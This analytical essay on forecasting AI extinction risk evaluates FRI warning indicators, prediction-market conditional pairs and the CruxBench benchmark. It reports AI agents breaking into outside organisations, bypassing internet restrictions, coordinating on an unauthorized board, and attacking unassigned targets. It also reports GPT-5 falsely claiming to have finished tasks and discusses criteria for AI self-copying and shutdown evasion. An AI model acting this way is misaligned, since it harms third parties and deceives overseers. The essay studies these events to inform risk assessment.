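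An analysis of AI forecasts on Metaculus, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead. A study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms found that crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 subjects, at horizons from hours to years. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) also reports systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, which are the areas that matter here.

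All of this evidence stops long before 2100. Even on the generous assumption that the factor of five from Mellers and colleagues holds at every distance, a superforecaster looking 75 years ahead would do only as well as an ordinary forecaster looking 15 years ahead, which may not be much better than guessing.

Forecasters also acquire their skill through feedback. Someone whose AI forecasts were too low in 2025 can find out and adjust, as the superforecasters on LEAP seem to have done, but no feedback will correct a forecaster who systematically underestimates or overestimates the chance that a powerful AI kills everyone. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also considers whether the lack of incentives on extinction questions biases even forecasters with excellent short-range records.

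The strongest reason for doubt is that the two tasks require different knowledge. To forecast next year's benchmark score, people mostly extend a trend and judge how hard companies will try to raise it. Forecasting extinction after AI passes every benchmark requires judging what goals such systems will have, whether people can control them and whether the survivors of a disaster could recover. None of these has a trend to extend. The results so far suggest that people who are good at forecasting near-term progress can hold almost any view on extinction.

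Short-range accuracy is still useful for ruling people out. The educated members of the public whom FRI tested on the tournament's questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile. People who do that badly on questions about the next three years deserve little trust on questions about the next eighty. But the superforecasters and the experts both pass this test easily, so it doesn't help in choosing between their respective forecasts of 0.38 and 3 percent. Accuracy deserves more weight on the nearer branches of a tree, particularly on how fast AI will improve, where the experts' 2022 forecasts were better, though both groups expected progress to be slower than it was. The 2030 results will extend the test to eight years, about a tenth of the time between the tournament and 2100.

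## Have the chosen indicators begun to occur?

Most of FRI's indicators have deadlines in 2030 or later, but those that ask whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" early. Of the six indicators below, one had probably occurred by October 2026, and two others may have, depending on how their wording is read. These verdicts are unofficial readings of the criteria. FRI doesn't appear to have ruled on any of these questions and doesn't need to yet.

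| Indicator | Deadline | What the answer depends on | Reading, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading lab's AI behaves deceptively | 2030 | Whether a lab's own public report is enough | Met |
| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | Whether halting agents or a training run counts as disabling a system | Disputable, leaning yes |
| Evaluators find AI that can copy itself, get resources and avoid shutdown | 2030 | Whether an evaluator finds all three abilities | Unmet |
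| AI makes purchases on its own at large scale | 2030 | Whether a general assistant counts as a purchasing product | Disputable |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | Market researchers' figures for every two-year period | Unmet, but apparently on course |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | Whether AI is responsible for locking out a large enough share of a population | Unmet |

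### The incidents of 2026

The first three indicators depend largely on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. In 2026, several agents reached external systems without authorization.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes the incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's own inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

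Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run reportedly bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

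The full criteria for FRI's questions are harder to apply than the titles. Someone who read only the titles would probably think that several of the questions had already come true.

### Deception without a costly incident

In their summary table, McCaslin and colleagues describe the deception question as one about what developers or experts conclude "after a costly incident". But the full criteria allow three routes to a yes, and only one has a cost threshold:

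- An unintended action by a top-three lab's system leads to an inquiry by the company, a government or an independent regulator, which reports that the system acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers or deployers.
- An unintended action by such a system causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that the system was hiding its plan or deceiving people about it.
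- A top lab publicly reports that a state-of-the-art system it created "engaged in 'deceptive' behavior", or something equivalent.

OpenAI seems to have satisfied the last of these in August 2025. In *Introducing GPT-5*, it reported that 2.1 percent of GPT-5's reasoning responses were deceptive in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, down from 4.8 percent for its earlier model o3. Much of the deception was fairly mundane, such as claiming to have completed a task when it hadn't. Even so, a leading lab had measured deception in its best model, called it deception and published the result, and the criteria don't require that anyone was harmed.

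"Met" is the more natural reading, because "deceptive" behaviour is enough on its own to satisfy the criteria. However, the interviewee who inspired the question had a narrower case in mind, in which a deployed AI does something "bad/deceptive" and an analysis of the fault finds that it wasn't a mistake. A company's statistic about routine conversations doesn't fit that description very well. Someone could also argue that "intentional misrepresentation" of a system's goals, another example in the criteria, implies something more sinister than a false claim to have finished some work.

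The Hugging Face attack might provide a second way to meet the criteria, because it was an unintended action and led to an inquiry by the company. Under the criteria, deception can include concealment and can be passive. METR found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. An investigator could reasonably call that concealment. But this part of the criteria would count that opinion only if it came from the developer, OpenAI, or a regulator, and METR is neither.

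If the question resolves yes, the result favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by about two to one, but only if both groups were forecasting the same thing. A superforecaster who pictured an expensive accident and an official inquiry may have been right that this was unlikely, and only overlooked how little the last route to a yes requires.

A related question in the adversarial collaboration avoids this problem, but FRI's label for it, "Power-seeking", is misleading. The question requires a model to show that it can keep deceiving human experts. GPT-5's false claims would be poor evidence of that ability, and an AI that openly took over a bank account might not meet the requirement either.

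### When is an AI shut down?

For the shutdown question to resolve yes, developers must try to "disable or destroy an AI system of their own creation" that cost at least $5 million to develop. The attempt must follow at least one of seven kinds of behaviour, including hacking and steps to get around the developers' efforts to restrict the system.

The July agents hacked an outside company, and the September agent got around a restriction. FRI calls these behaviours "power-seeking", but the criteria include no test of motive. METR thought the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. Few people would call that seeking power, though a system that pursues a narrow goal by breaking into other people's computers is close to what many of the concerned experts feared.

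The leading models of 2026 almost certainly exceed the $5 million cost threshold. McCaslin and colleagues cite an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, a program that played the board game Go, cost $35 million in 2017.

It is difficult to judge whether the "disable or destroy" condition has been met. OpenAI moved to contain the July agents after it identified them, and it stopped the affected training run in September. It then said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The question requires only an attempt, and doesn't require the system to stay disabled, which supports a yes. Someone arguing for a no could reply that an agent is a running copy of a model, so a company can stop hundreds of agents without disabling the underlying model. A company can also resume a training run from a saved version.

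The September case is the stronger of the two. The developer halted the system because it had broken its restrictions, so a reasonable judge would probably lean towards yes. The judge could still say no if they read the indicator as requiring the developer to retire the model.

Other decisions from the same months look relevant but fit the wording less well. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope. A model that a company keeps for internal use isn't disabled. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Stopping these activities isn't clearly the same as stopping a system.

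Rosenberg and colleagues used a nearly identical question with a $10 million threshold. They list it among the questions due by 2030, but its text contains no deadline. If the September halt counts, it happened four years before the collaboration's deadline and 24 years before the one in the trees study. The skeptics' median forecast for such an event was 5 percent, but they didn't expect it to make them much more worried about catastrophe.

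### The leading crux

The collaboration's strongest crux is harder to satisfy because an evaluator must conclude that AI systems have several abilities, and an incident that merely suggests one of them isn't enough. METR, or a project with similar aims, must find that state-of-the-art models can make workable plans for copying themselves, obtain resources, and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'".

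METR's August inquiry into how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate in ways their developer didn't intend, and that they can get into systems they have no right to use. Such access is relevant to obtaining resources. But neither incident at OpenAI shows that an AI can resist being shut down. In September, OpenAI stopped the training run. In July, OpenAI took a week after the attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. This delay suggests that an AI might avoid shutdown for a while because nobody knows there is anything to shut down, but it doesn't show that an AI could defeat an attempt to stop it.

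Some of the most worrying test results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested a version of GPT-6 Astra before release with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*). The crux allows tests that closely simulate the real world, so a simulation can count. But attacking the wrong target is not evidence that a model can copy itself or survive its developer's attempts to stop it.

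The indicator is unmet, since neither METR nor AISI appears to have concluded that a model has all three abilities. But given the July and September incidents, the chance that it will be met by 2030 seems higher than the median skeptic's estimate of 1 percent.

The answer depends largely on how an evaluator interprets the shutdown requirement. An AI might become hard to remove completely by keeping a few spare copies on rented computers, which would be much easier than breaking into a guarded data centre to find hardware capable of running it. The criteria leave the evaluator to decide whether the easier feat would be enough.

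The two versions of this crux could get different answers. In the version on which participants spent ten minutes, only ARC Evals (now METR) could make the finding. The longer version also accepts findings from projects with similar goals. AISI might qualify, but a panel of researchers from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), or a similar group chosen by the organisers, would have to decide. If several evaluators disagreed, a panel of experts would try to establish what most of the evaluators believed. So a positive finding from AISI alone could produce a yes on the longer version and leave the ten-minute version unresolved. The rules don't account for evaluators changing what they study. If METR and the others concentrated on measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete, models might acquire all three abilities without anyone publishing the conclusion that the question requires.

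### Purchases, revenue and blacklists

The incidents have little bearing on the other three indicators. The question about purchases began with an interviewee's suggestion that AI might buy more than $1 million of goods or services a year on its own. McCaslin and colleagues keep that figure in their short summary of the question. A single large company could pass it easily, but the full criteria demand much more. One of these has to happen by 2030:

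- A senior executive of a company that makes or sells goods, with revenue of at least $500 million, says that AI performs at least 40 percent of its purchasing work on its own.
- A representative survey of chief executives finds that companies in the S&P 500 complete an average of 10 percent of their purchasing through AI without direct human involvement.
- AI products "designed to autonomously make complex, novel purchasing decisions" bring in at least $10 billion or have at least a million users.

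General surveys of AI at work don't show whether any of these indicators have begun to occur. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The figure doesn't show how many of those agents buy anything, since they may be writing software or answering customers.

The threshold of a million users is the easiest to reach. Popular AI assistants have far more users than that, and some can help people shop. But a shopping function doesn't necessarily make a general assistant a product "designed" for autonomous purchasing, and finding a cheap flight for somebody to approve is not a very "complex, novel" decision. The question also doesn't specify whether to count everyone who has the assistant or only those who let it buy things. The indicator may already have occurred if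 the question is read broadly, but checking a narrow reading would require figures that companies have little reason to publish.

The revenue trend is much clearer. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's yearly revenue rate rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the rate had more than tripled again by September. Even if the latest figure is somewhat too high, OpenAI's revenue has grown far faster than the question requires.

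The answer depends on revenue from deep learning as a whole, not on OpenAI's sales. For a yes, at least one of four market research firms must report that this revenue "at least doubled over each two year period between 2023 and 2030". (The list includes "BBC Research", presumably a misprint for BCC Research.) These firms choose what to count as deep learning revenue, so the answer could depend on whether they include chips or other products. A yes isn't possible until figures for 2030 exist, but a no could come much sooner if revenue fails to double over a two-year period.

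Because revenue must double in "each two year period", a very fast early boom makes a yes harder to sustain. If revenue grew steadily by 41.4 percent a year, it would double every two years and be about 11 times its 2023 level by 2030, and the answer would be yes. If it instead grew tenfold between 2023 and 2026, then by 35 percent a year until 2030, it would reach 33 times its 2023 level, but the answer would be no, because two years of 35 percent growth multiply revenue by only 1.82. A forecaster who sees a no in 2029 would therefore have to check whether AI had disappointed investors or had become an enormous industry early.

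The indicator of administrative disempowerment appears not to have been met, either in the sense the interviewee intended or on any other natural reading. Agents got into organisations' systems in the incidents of 2026, but the published accounts don't describe AI locking a large share of any population out of its money, elections or housing.

A less natural reading could produce a yes even if nobody noticed a warning shot. If a country required AI to check people's ages before they opened social media accounts, and the software turned away enough people, the policy might count as restricting access to "parts or functions of the internet". That would depend partly on whether the AI or the legislature was "responsible" for the restriction.

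The criterion for housing and jobs depends on what "legally restricting" means. If "legally" means "by force of law", the criterion is very hard to meet. If it only means "without breaking the law", ordinary software that screens tenants or job applicants might meet it. The superforecaster whose forecast of extinction would rise a hundredfold if the criterion were met surely wasn't thinking of tenant screening.

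### A late indicator that may come early

FRI listed one of the experts' most informative questions under 2070, but that question could resolve around the end of this decade. It describes a scenario in which people spend heavily on AI, find alignment hard and give safety little political attention.

The deadline depends on spending. Once the world has spent a total of $1 trillion, in 2022 dollars, on computing power for machine learning, FRI has three years to see whether the other conditions hold. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts those four companies' capital spending at $410 billion for 2025 and about $725 billion for 2026, which is more than $1.1 trillion in two years. Some of that doesn't count because it pays for buildings and ordinary cloud computing, and inflation reduces its value in 2022 dollars. But other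 companies and governments are spending too, and these four were already spending before 2025. The total probably passed $1 trillion recently or will soon.

The condition about politics fails only if members of the US Congress, during one of those years, mention AI safety or alignment nearly as often as they mentioned Covid in 2021. That level would be very hard to reach, even with Senate and regulatory inquiries into AI companies under way, so the outcome depends mainly on a panel nominated by the people who led Open Philanthropy in 2022. More than half of the panel must strongly agree that alignment appears difficult and that most systems built in an economically useful way would be dangerous.

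An early answer would be useful because the experts in the trees study expected to learn much more from FRI's later questions than from those due by 2030. But it would come from a panel chosen by former leaders of one funder, and skeptics in the collaboration gave little weight to the opinions of alignment researchers.

### Who would decide?

The deception question, the collaboration's leading crux, and the question about AI spending all involve expert panels, none of which appears to exist yet. That is reasonable for questions due in 2030 or later, and a panel can handle cases the question writers didn't foresee. But it also means forecasters have to predict what the panel will do. Someone forecasting the deception question's $10,000 route has to predict what an AI will do, whether anyone will convene experts, and what those experts will consider concealment.

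FRI sometimes improved its wording while a study was under way. In May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues clarified the collaboration's question about two increasingly harmful AI incidents. They excluded harm that could plausibly have happened without advanced AI, such as harm from drones in Ukraine, and specified that a fall in a company's market value wouldn't count as damage. The second clarification already looks useful, because bad news about an AI company could easily erase $1 billion of its market value in an afternoon. The indicators in this section would benefit from similar clarifications of "disable", "designed" and "responsible", preferably before anybody knows which answer each clarification would favour.

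Some questions in the list by McCaslin and colleagues also have a coded year earlier than the deadline in their text. A question coded for 2027, on whether young machine learning researchers take alignment seriously, has a 2030 deadline. Another, about an international body that sets standards for AI, appears under 2030 but allows until 2050.

The earliest question on the list is due in 2026. It resolves yes if at least two of these are true:

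- journals in the upper half by impact have published at least three academic review articles that AI systems generated alone
- at least three apps that AI systems wrote alone are in commercial use
- more than 70 percent of the authors of highly cited mechanical engineering articles from 2025 say they couldn't do their current research without AI

Most software developers would now find the condition about apps unremarkable, but the word "solely" makes it hard to verify, since a person usually chooses what to build and corrects the result. The condition about a journal article is hard to verify for the same reason, and somebody would have to run the survey of engineers. FRI left this question out of its main survey, so the result won't test anyone's considered forecast of extinction, but resolving the question would still be good practice for 2030.

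### Have forecasters changed their minds as they predicted?

People who make a conditional forecast are partly predicting how their own estimate will change if the condition occurs. On average, the superforecasters said that deceptive AI would make extinction about three times as likely, while the experts expected hardly any change. If the deception indicator has occurred, FRI could ask both groups for new forecasts and see whether their estimates changed by roughly those amounts.

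FRI doesn't appear to have published a later re-survey of the participants in either study, though McCaslin and colleagues proposed a follow-up once the 2030 questions begin to resolve.

The adversarial collaboration compared its participants' forecasts over eight weeks, years before its indicators were due. The repeated forecasts in the trees study cover a longer period. Two superforecasters made slight changes between the main survey of July 2023 and a supplementary one, and these raised the average from 0.25 to 0.26 percent. Larger changes came in the survey of sixteen combinations in early 2024, when one person went from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and another from 1 to 4.2 percent. These changes don't show whether anyone updated as predicted, and all four indicators in that survey were still years from their deadlines.

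Two of the seven respondents roughly quadrupled their forecasts in less than a year, and nobody's fell. A coherent forecaster can assign at most a one-in-four chance to her forecast ever quadrupling. With so few respondents, all following the same news, this could easily happen even if everyone was coherent. But it suggests that a forecast of 0.1 or 1 percent can be less settled than it looks.

The Metaculus series from McCaslin and colleagues, which runs until July 2100, could provide a rougher check. If one of its four indicators occurs, anyone can compare the crowd's earlier conditional forecast with its new forecast of extinction. But the forecasters may have changed by then, so a difference wouldn't show that any individual had failed to update as promised.

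A better test would be to ask the original respondents now, while the events of 2026 are fresh. FRI could ask whether they think the deception and shutdown indicators have occurred, then ask for their current forecast of extinction. If a superforecaster says the indicators have occurred but hasn't become more worried, she would have to explain what her conditional forecast meant. If she says they haven't occurred, she may have pictured a different event from the one in the criteria, and FRI would want to know that before relying on her answers in 2030.

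## Can prediction markets and language models find better indicators?

FRI's conditional trees study relied on long interviews and on ratings from fewer than twenty people. Public forecasting platforms could supply many more forecasters, and language models could write indicators far more cheaply. FRI has put its questions on two platforms, where few people have answered them, and some of its staff have helped test how well language models choose indicators. The best models did somewhat better than chance, but the test used questions that resolve within months.

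### Conditional pairs

Metaculus already had a format for conditional forecasts when McCaslin and colleagues took the extinction question and four indicators to the site in August 2024. *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B') With New Conditional Pairs* introduced this format, the conditional pair. It consists of two questions about the same later event, one assuming that an earlier event happens and the other assuming that it doesn't.

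In a Metaculus conditional pair, forecasters estimate the probability of a "child" event both if an earlier "parent" event happens and if it doesn't. FRI asked for only one of these forecasts in its main survey and calculated the other. In the example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the parent is Microsoft's search engine Bing reaching a 5 percent market share by March 2024, and the child is the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, falling below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters gave the child a 56 percent chance if Bing reached 5 percent and a 44 percent chance if it didn't.

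Once the parent question resolves, Metaculus scores only the forecast for the branch that happened. This gives people a reason to be honest on both branches, but little reason to work hard on an unlikely one. Someone who gives the parent a 1 percent chance of resolving yes expects her forecast for the yes branch to affect her score one time in a hundred.

In FRI's pairs, the parent question's outcome will determine the branch in 2030 or 2050, and the child question will stay open until 2100. Extinction forecasts will still be hard to score, because no one would be left to score them if extinction happened. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a half-joking comment that advised anyone answering a Metaculus extinction question to enter the lowest possible probability.

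### How many people took part?

The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, which lbiii (2024) posted for FRI, had 44 forecasters in January 2025. Their median was 1 percent but their mean was 19.1 percent, so the upper half of the forecasts must have averaged at least 37 percent. This split looks a lot like the one between FRI's superforecasters and experts, although some of the high answers may have been careless. By October, 76 people had answered, and the community forecast was 2 percent.

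Even this small change would cause trouble for anyone using the forecast to measure indicators. A move from 1 to 2 percent has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.0056 bits, or 7 percent of the maximum. The best indicator in FRI's study averaged 6.3 percent of the maximum with the superforecasters. If a warning sign had appeared between January and October, it could have looked like an excellent indicator even though the forecast had changed only because 32 more people had answered.

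The indicators drew fewer forecasters. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters in January 2025, with a community forecast of 7.9 percent. Only eight superforecasters rated the question for FRI, but FRI had asked them to spend about 20 minutes on it.

FRI also used Manifold, where people trade mostly with play money. In May 2025, a market on whether an AI system will be shut down before 2050 for exhibiting power-seeking behaviour gave a 66 percent probability, apparently with eight traders. In December 2025, a market on whether there will be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment before 2030 gave 34 percent, apparently with five traders. The conditional version, *Conditional on the following events*, seems to have attracted only two traders by May 2026. That market gave these probabilities of extinction.

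| Indicator | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Power-seeking AI shut down by 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Response to an AI catastrophe before 2050 is insufficient | 66% | 4% |

At least one of these prices is almost certainly wrong. An overall forecast has to lie between the forecasts on its two branches, so the risk of extinction is between 5 and 13 percent according to the revenue row, and between 13 and 45 percent according to the shutdown row. Both can be true only if the risk is exactly 13 percent, revenue is certain to keep doubling, and there is no chance of a shutdown. But a year earlier, Manifold's traders had given a shutdown a 66 percent chance. In a busy market, somebody would probably have noticed the conflict and traded on it.

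Both branches of the last row assume an AI catastrophe, so neither covers a future without one. The Metaculus version is also conditional on one. In October 2025, 34 forecasters gave an 80 percent chance that the response would be insufficient *if* AI killed more than a million people. FRI's superforecasters had answered a different question, giving a 6 percent chance that AI would kill a million people *and* the response would fail.

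Experts may be especially hard to attract. McCaslin and colleagues point out that experts have little time, may find the websites hard to learn, and may not care about points that matter only within the forecasting community.

### How CruxBench scores an indicator

Dai and colleagues avoid the shortage of forecasters by using questions on which people already bet. Their benchmark, CruxBench, published in September 2026, measures how well language models choose indicators. It uses Polymarket, where people bet real money on world events. From 108,101 Polymarket questions, Dai and colleagues kept 293, leaving out sports, cryptocurrency and weather, as well as near-duplicates and questions with little trading. Each remaining question serves as an ultimate question, and the test has three steps:

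1. A language model reads up to ten news articles about the question, without access to the web, and writes one yes-or-no indicator that should resolve within the next 30 days. The instructions forbid it to repeat the ultimate question with an earlier deadline.
2. A second model searches the news to decide whether the indicator came out yes or no, and exactly when. A third model checks the time. Indicators that the second model can't resolve score zero.
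3. Dai and colleagues compare the average price of the ultimate question in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after. They treat the prices as probabilities and calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them.

When people checked a sample of the second model's rulings, they agreed with 92.6 percent of them.

An indicator's value of information (VOI) is an average over what would happen after a yes and after a no, but a price history shows only what happened after the answer that occurred. In the earlier shutdown example, where a yes had a 20 percent chance, an observer would record 0.0190 bits after a yes or 0.0022 bits after a no, and neither equals the VOI of 0.0056 bits.

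But if a model writes a hundred such indicators, about twenty should come out yes and eighty no, and the average score will be

(20 × 0.0190 + 80 × 0.0022) / 100 ≈ 0.0056

Each indicator's score is random, with an expected value equal to its VOI, so the mean of many scores approaches the mean VOI even when the indicators differ. CruxBench can therefore compare models but can't measure the VOI of a particular question.

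The calculation works only if prices behave like coherent forecasts, with no predictable drift. Dai and colleagues sorted 2,088 price changes into ten groups by starting price. In every group, the average price after the change was within one percentage point of the average before.

### Slightly better than random timing

The table gives the average score for each model. "Random timing" is the average score over every hour in the window, and "hindsight" uses the hour with the biggest price change. The last column estimates the same quantity from the average drop in entropy.

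| Source of indicators | Score (bits) | 95% interval | Drop in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 | 0.009 |
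| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 | 0.199 |

Prices are always moving, so even a meaningless indicator gets some score. Random timing would score nearly half as much as the best model. The average price move was 2.7 percentage points around the time one of Claude's indicators resolved, compared with 1.9 points at a random time.

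Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing. Dai and colleagues didn't adjust for testing eight models, and with the simplest adjustment the results for Gemini and GPT-5.4 would no longer be significant. The last column is another reason for caution, because the two measures would agree if there were enough questions, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is last by one and fourth by the other. Dai and colleagues prefer the first measure because it is usually less noisy when price changes are small. It also can't go below zero. The entropy measure can, so a scandal that cut a candidate's chances from 90 to 50 percent would score −0.53 bits even though voters had learned something.

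The scores correlate strongly (0.90) with an index of the models' general capability, but the sample is only eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the leading systems of early 2026. The usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 0.98. More capable models probably choose better indicators, but how much better is uncertain.

### Arrested or charged?

After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, Polymarket had a question on whether any of the jewels would be returned by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed as an indicator that French police would identify or arrest a suspect by mid-November. DeepSeek's version required somebody to be both arrested and charged.

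French authorities announced two arrests on 25 October, and the price rose from about 24 to 43 percent. Claude's indicator resolved at that moment and scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, so DeepSeek's scored 0.002. Both models had recognised that the police investigation mattered, but one extra condition removed almost the whole score. (Llama 3.1 8B ignored its instructions and just moved the deadline for recovering the jewels forward. It scored 0.0002.)

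Small differences in wording were common. Among very similar indicators that both included a numerical threshold, 84 percent of pairs used different numbers.

The example also shows a weakness in the scoring. An indicator's score depends on when it resolves, so two indicators that resolve at the same moment get the same score regardless of their content. Another Polymarket question was whether NewJeans, a South Korean pop group in a dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. GPT-5.4's indicator was an announcement of formal talks about restarting the group's activities. Llama 3.3's was only a public statement by the group or its members about their plans. When news of the group's return came on 12 November, both indicators resolved yes and both scored 0.50 bits. But Llama's would also have resolved yes if the members had said they planned to stay at home.

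For indicators that resolve no, timing causes the opposite problem. About 64 percent of indicators resolved no because the window closed before anything happened. Suppose traders give an arrest a 50 percent chance at the start of the month. If the police arrest nobody, that chance shrinks day by day, and by the last evening, reaching the deadline reveals almost nothing new. CruxBench compares prices only around the deadline, so it misses most of what the month without an arrest revealed. It measures the surprise left when an indicator resolves, which can be much less than the information the indicator offered when the model wrote it.

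Dai and colleagues acknowledge that other news can move a price on the same day. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of such coincidences on the ranking of models, but it can't show which event caused a particular price change.

### Did the indicators help anyone forecast?

A price change shows that traders reacted, but they may have been wrong to. Dai and colleagues therefore gave three other models the same news articles and asked them to forecast the ultimate questions with and without an indicator and its eventual answer. Claude's indicators improved the average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. Indicators from all eight models improved the score at least slightly, but GPT-5.4's didn't make the forecasters any better at telling which ultimate questions would resolve yes. Many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring indicators were about announcements and stated intentions, which can move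 a price without committing anyone to act.

Better-scoring models tended to produce more helpful indicators, with a correlation of 0.65 for the Brier score. With eight models, that correlation falls just short of significance on a conventional two-sided test.

The direct link between the indicators' answers and the final outcomes was weak. Indicators came out yes 32.4 percent of the time when the ultimate question came out yes and 29.5 percent of the time when it came out no, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The difference could easily be due to chance. The ratio probably understates how useful the indicators were, because a yes on an indicator can also make a yes on the ultimate question less likely. For example, Claude proposed an appeal by NewJeans against a court ruling as an indicator. An appeal would have made a return less likely, and such indicators count as misleading in this comparison.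 For each of the three strongest models, the difference was between 11 and 12 percentage points, though none of these differences was significant by itself.

Applying these results to extinction from AI requires a long extrapolation. All the ultimate questions had resolved by late March 2026, less than seven months after the start of the test period. Dai and colleagues also excluded periods in which a price stayed within ten points of 0 or 100 percent, so a question whose price stayed at either group's median in the 2022 tournament, 0.38 or 3 percent, would not have qualified. Newer models may also have seen the answers in training, so testing them fairly would require questions that have not yet resolved.

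### Writing questions by the thousand

Language models can already do much of the work that FRI's question writers did by hand. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. The agents searched the web, proposed 14,073 questions and added criteria for resolving them. Other agents then checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. After the agents rejected weak questions and removed duplicates, 1,499 remained.

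An experienced forecaster carefully resolved 100 of these questions and found three that had no valid answer. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4 percent of the questions are faulty, compared with a historical rate of about 8 percent at Metaculus. Their range of uncertainty is 1.1 to 8.4 percent, so the agents may be no better than Metaculus. Forecasters who read a separate sample rejected 8 percent as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and another 17 percent as trivial or uninteresting.

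The agents resolved about 95 percent of questions correctly. They had most trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened, and one model tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. FRI's indicators would be even harder to resolve. More searching won't establish whether stopping a few hundred agents counts as disabling an AI system, so it would be more useful to have a model look for such ambiguities before anyone makes a forecast.

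Bosse and colleagues also tested whether smaller questions improve forecasts. For 500 of their questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast each of them. Gemini 3 Pro then used all this material to forecast the main question. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the subquestions. This test is closer than CruxBench to using a conditional tree, where the forecaster has forecasts of the indicators but doesn't yet know their outcomes. However, the subquestions involved extra research, some of it done two days later, which may explain the improvement.

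### Trees about baseball

Thinking about details first can make people's predictions worse. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made predictions about 724 professional sports games. People who made detailed predictions, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting more general outcomes, such as who would win. Kelly ruled out fatigue and inattention as explanations.

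The participants in Kelly's experiments didn't build trees, and the researchers hadn't picked the details for their value of information. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about FRI's survey of sixteen combinations, after which two superforecasters gave much higher forecasts of extinction than before. The later forecasts may not have been better, even though more thought had gone into them.

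FRI's baseball experiment, which McCaslin and colleagues mention in one sentence, could help settle the matter, but FRI doesn't appear to have published the results. Forecasts about baseball can be checked in a way that forecasts about extinction can't. Before each game, a forecaster could estimate the home team's chance of winning if it leads after five innings, and its chance if it doesn't. Over a season, researchers could check whether home teams that led after five innings won as often as she predicted, and whether the indicators she considered most informative really improved her forecasts.

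Bad results would be more informative than good ones, because people who can't give accurate conditional forecasts about a familiar game with plentiful statistics are unlikely to manage it for AI. People who do well may simply have looked up how often teams with a lead go on to win, and there are no such statistics on how often extinction follows the shutdown of a power-seeking AI.

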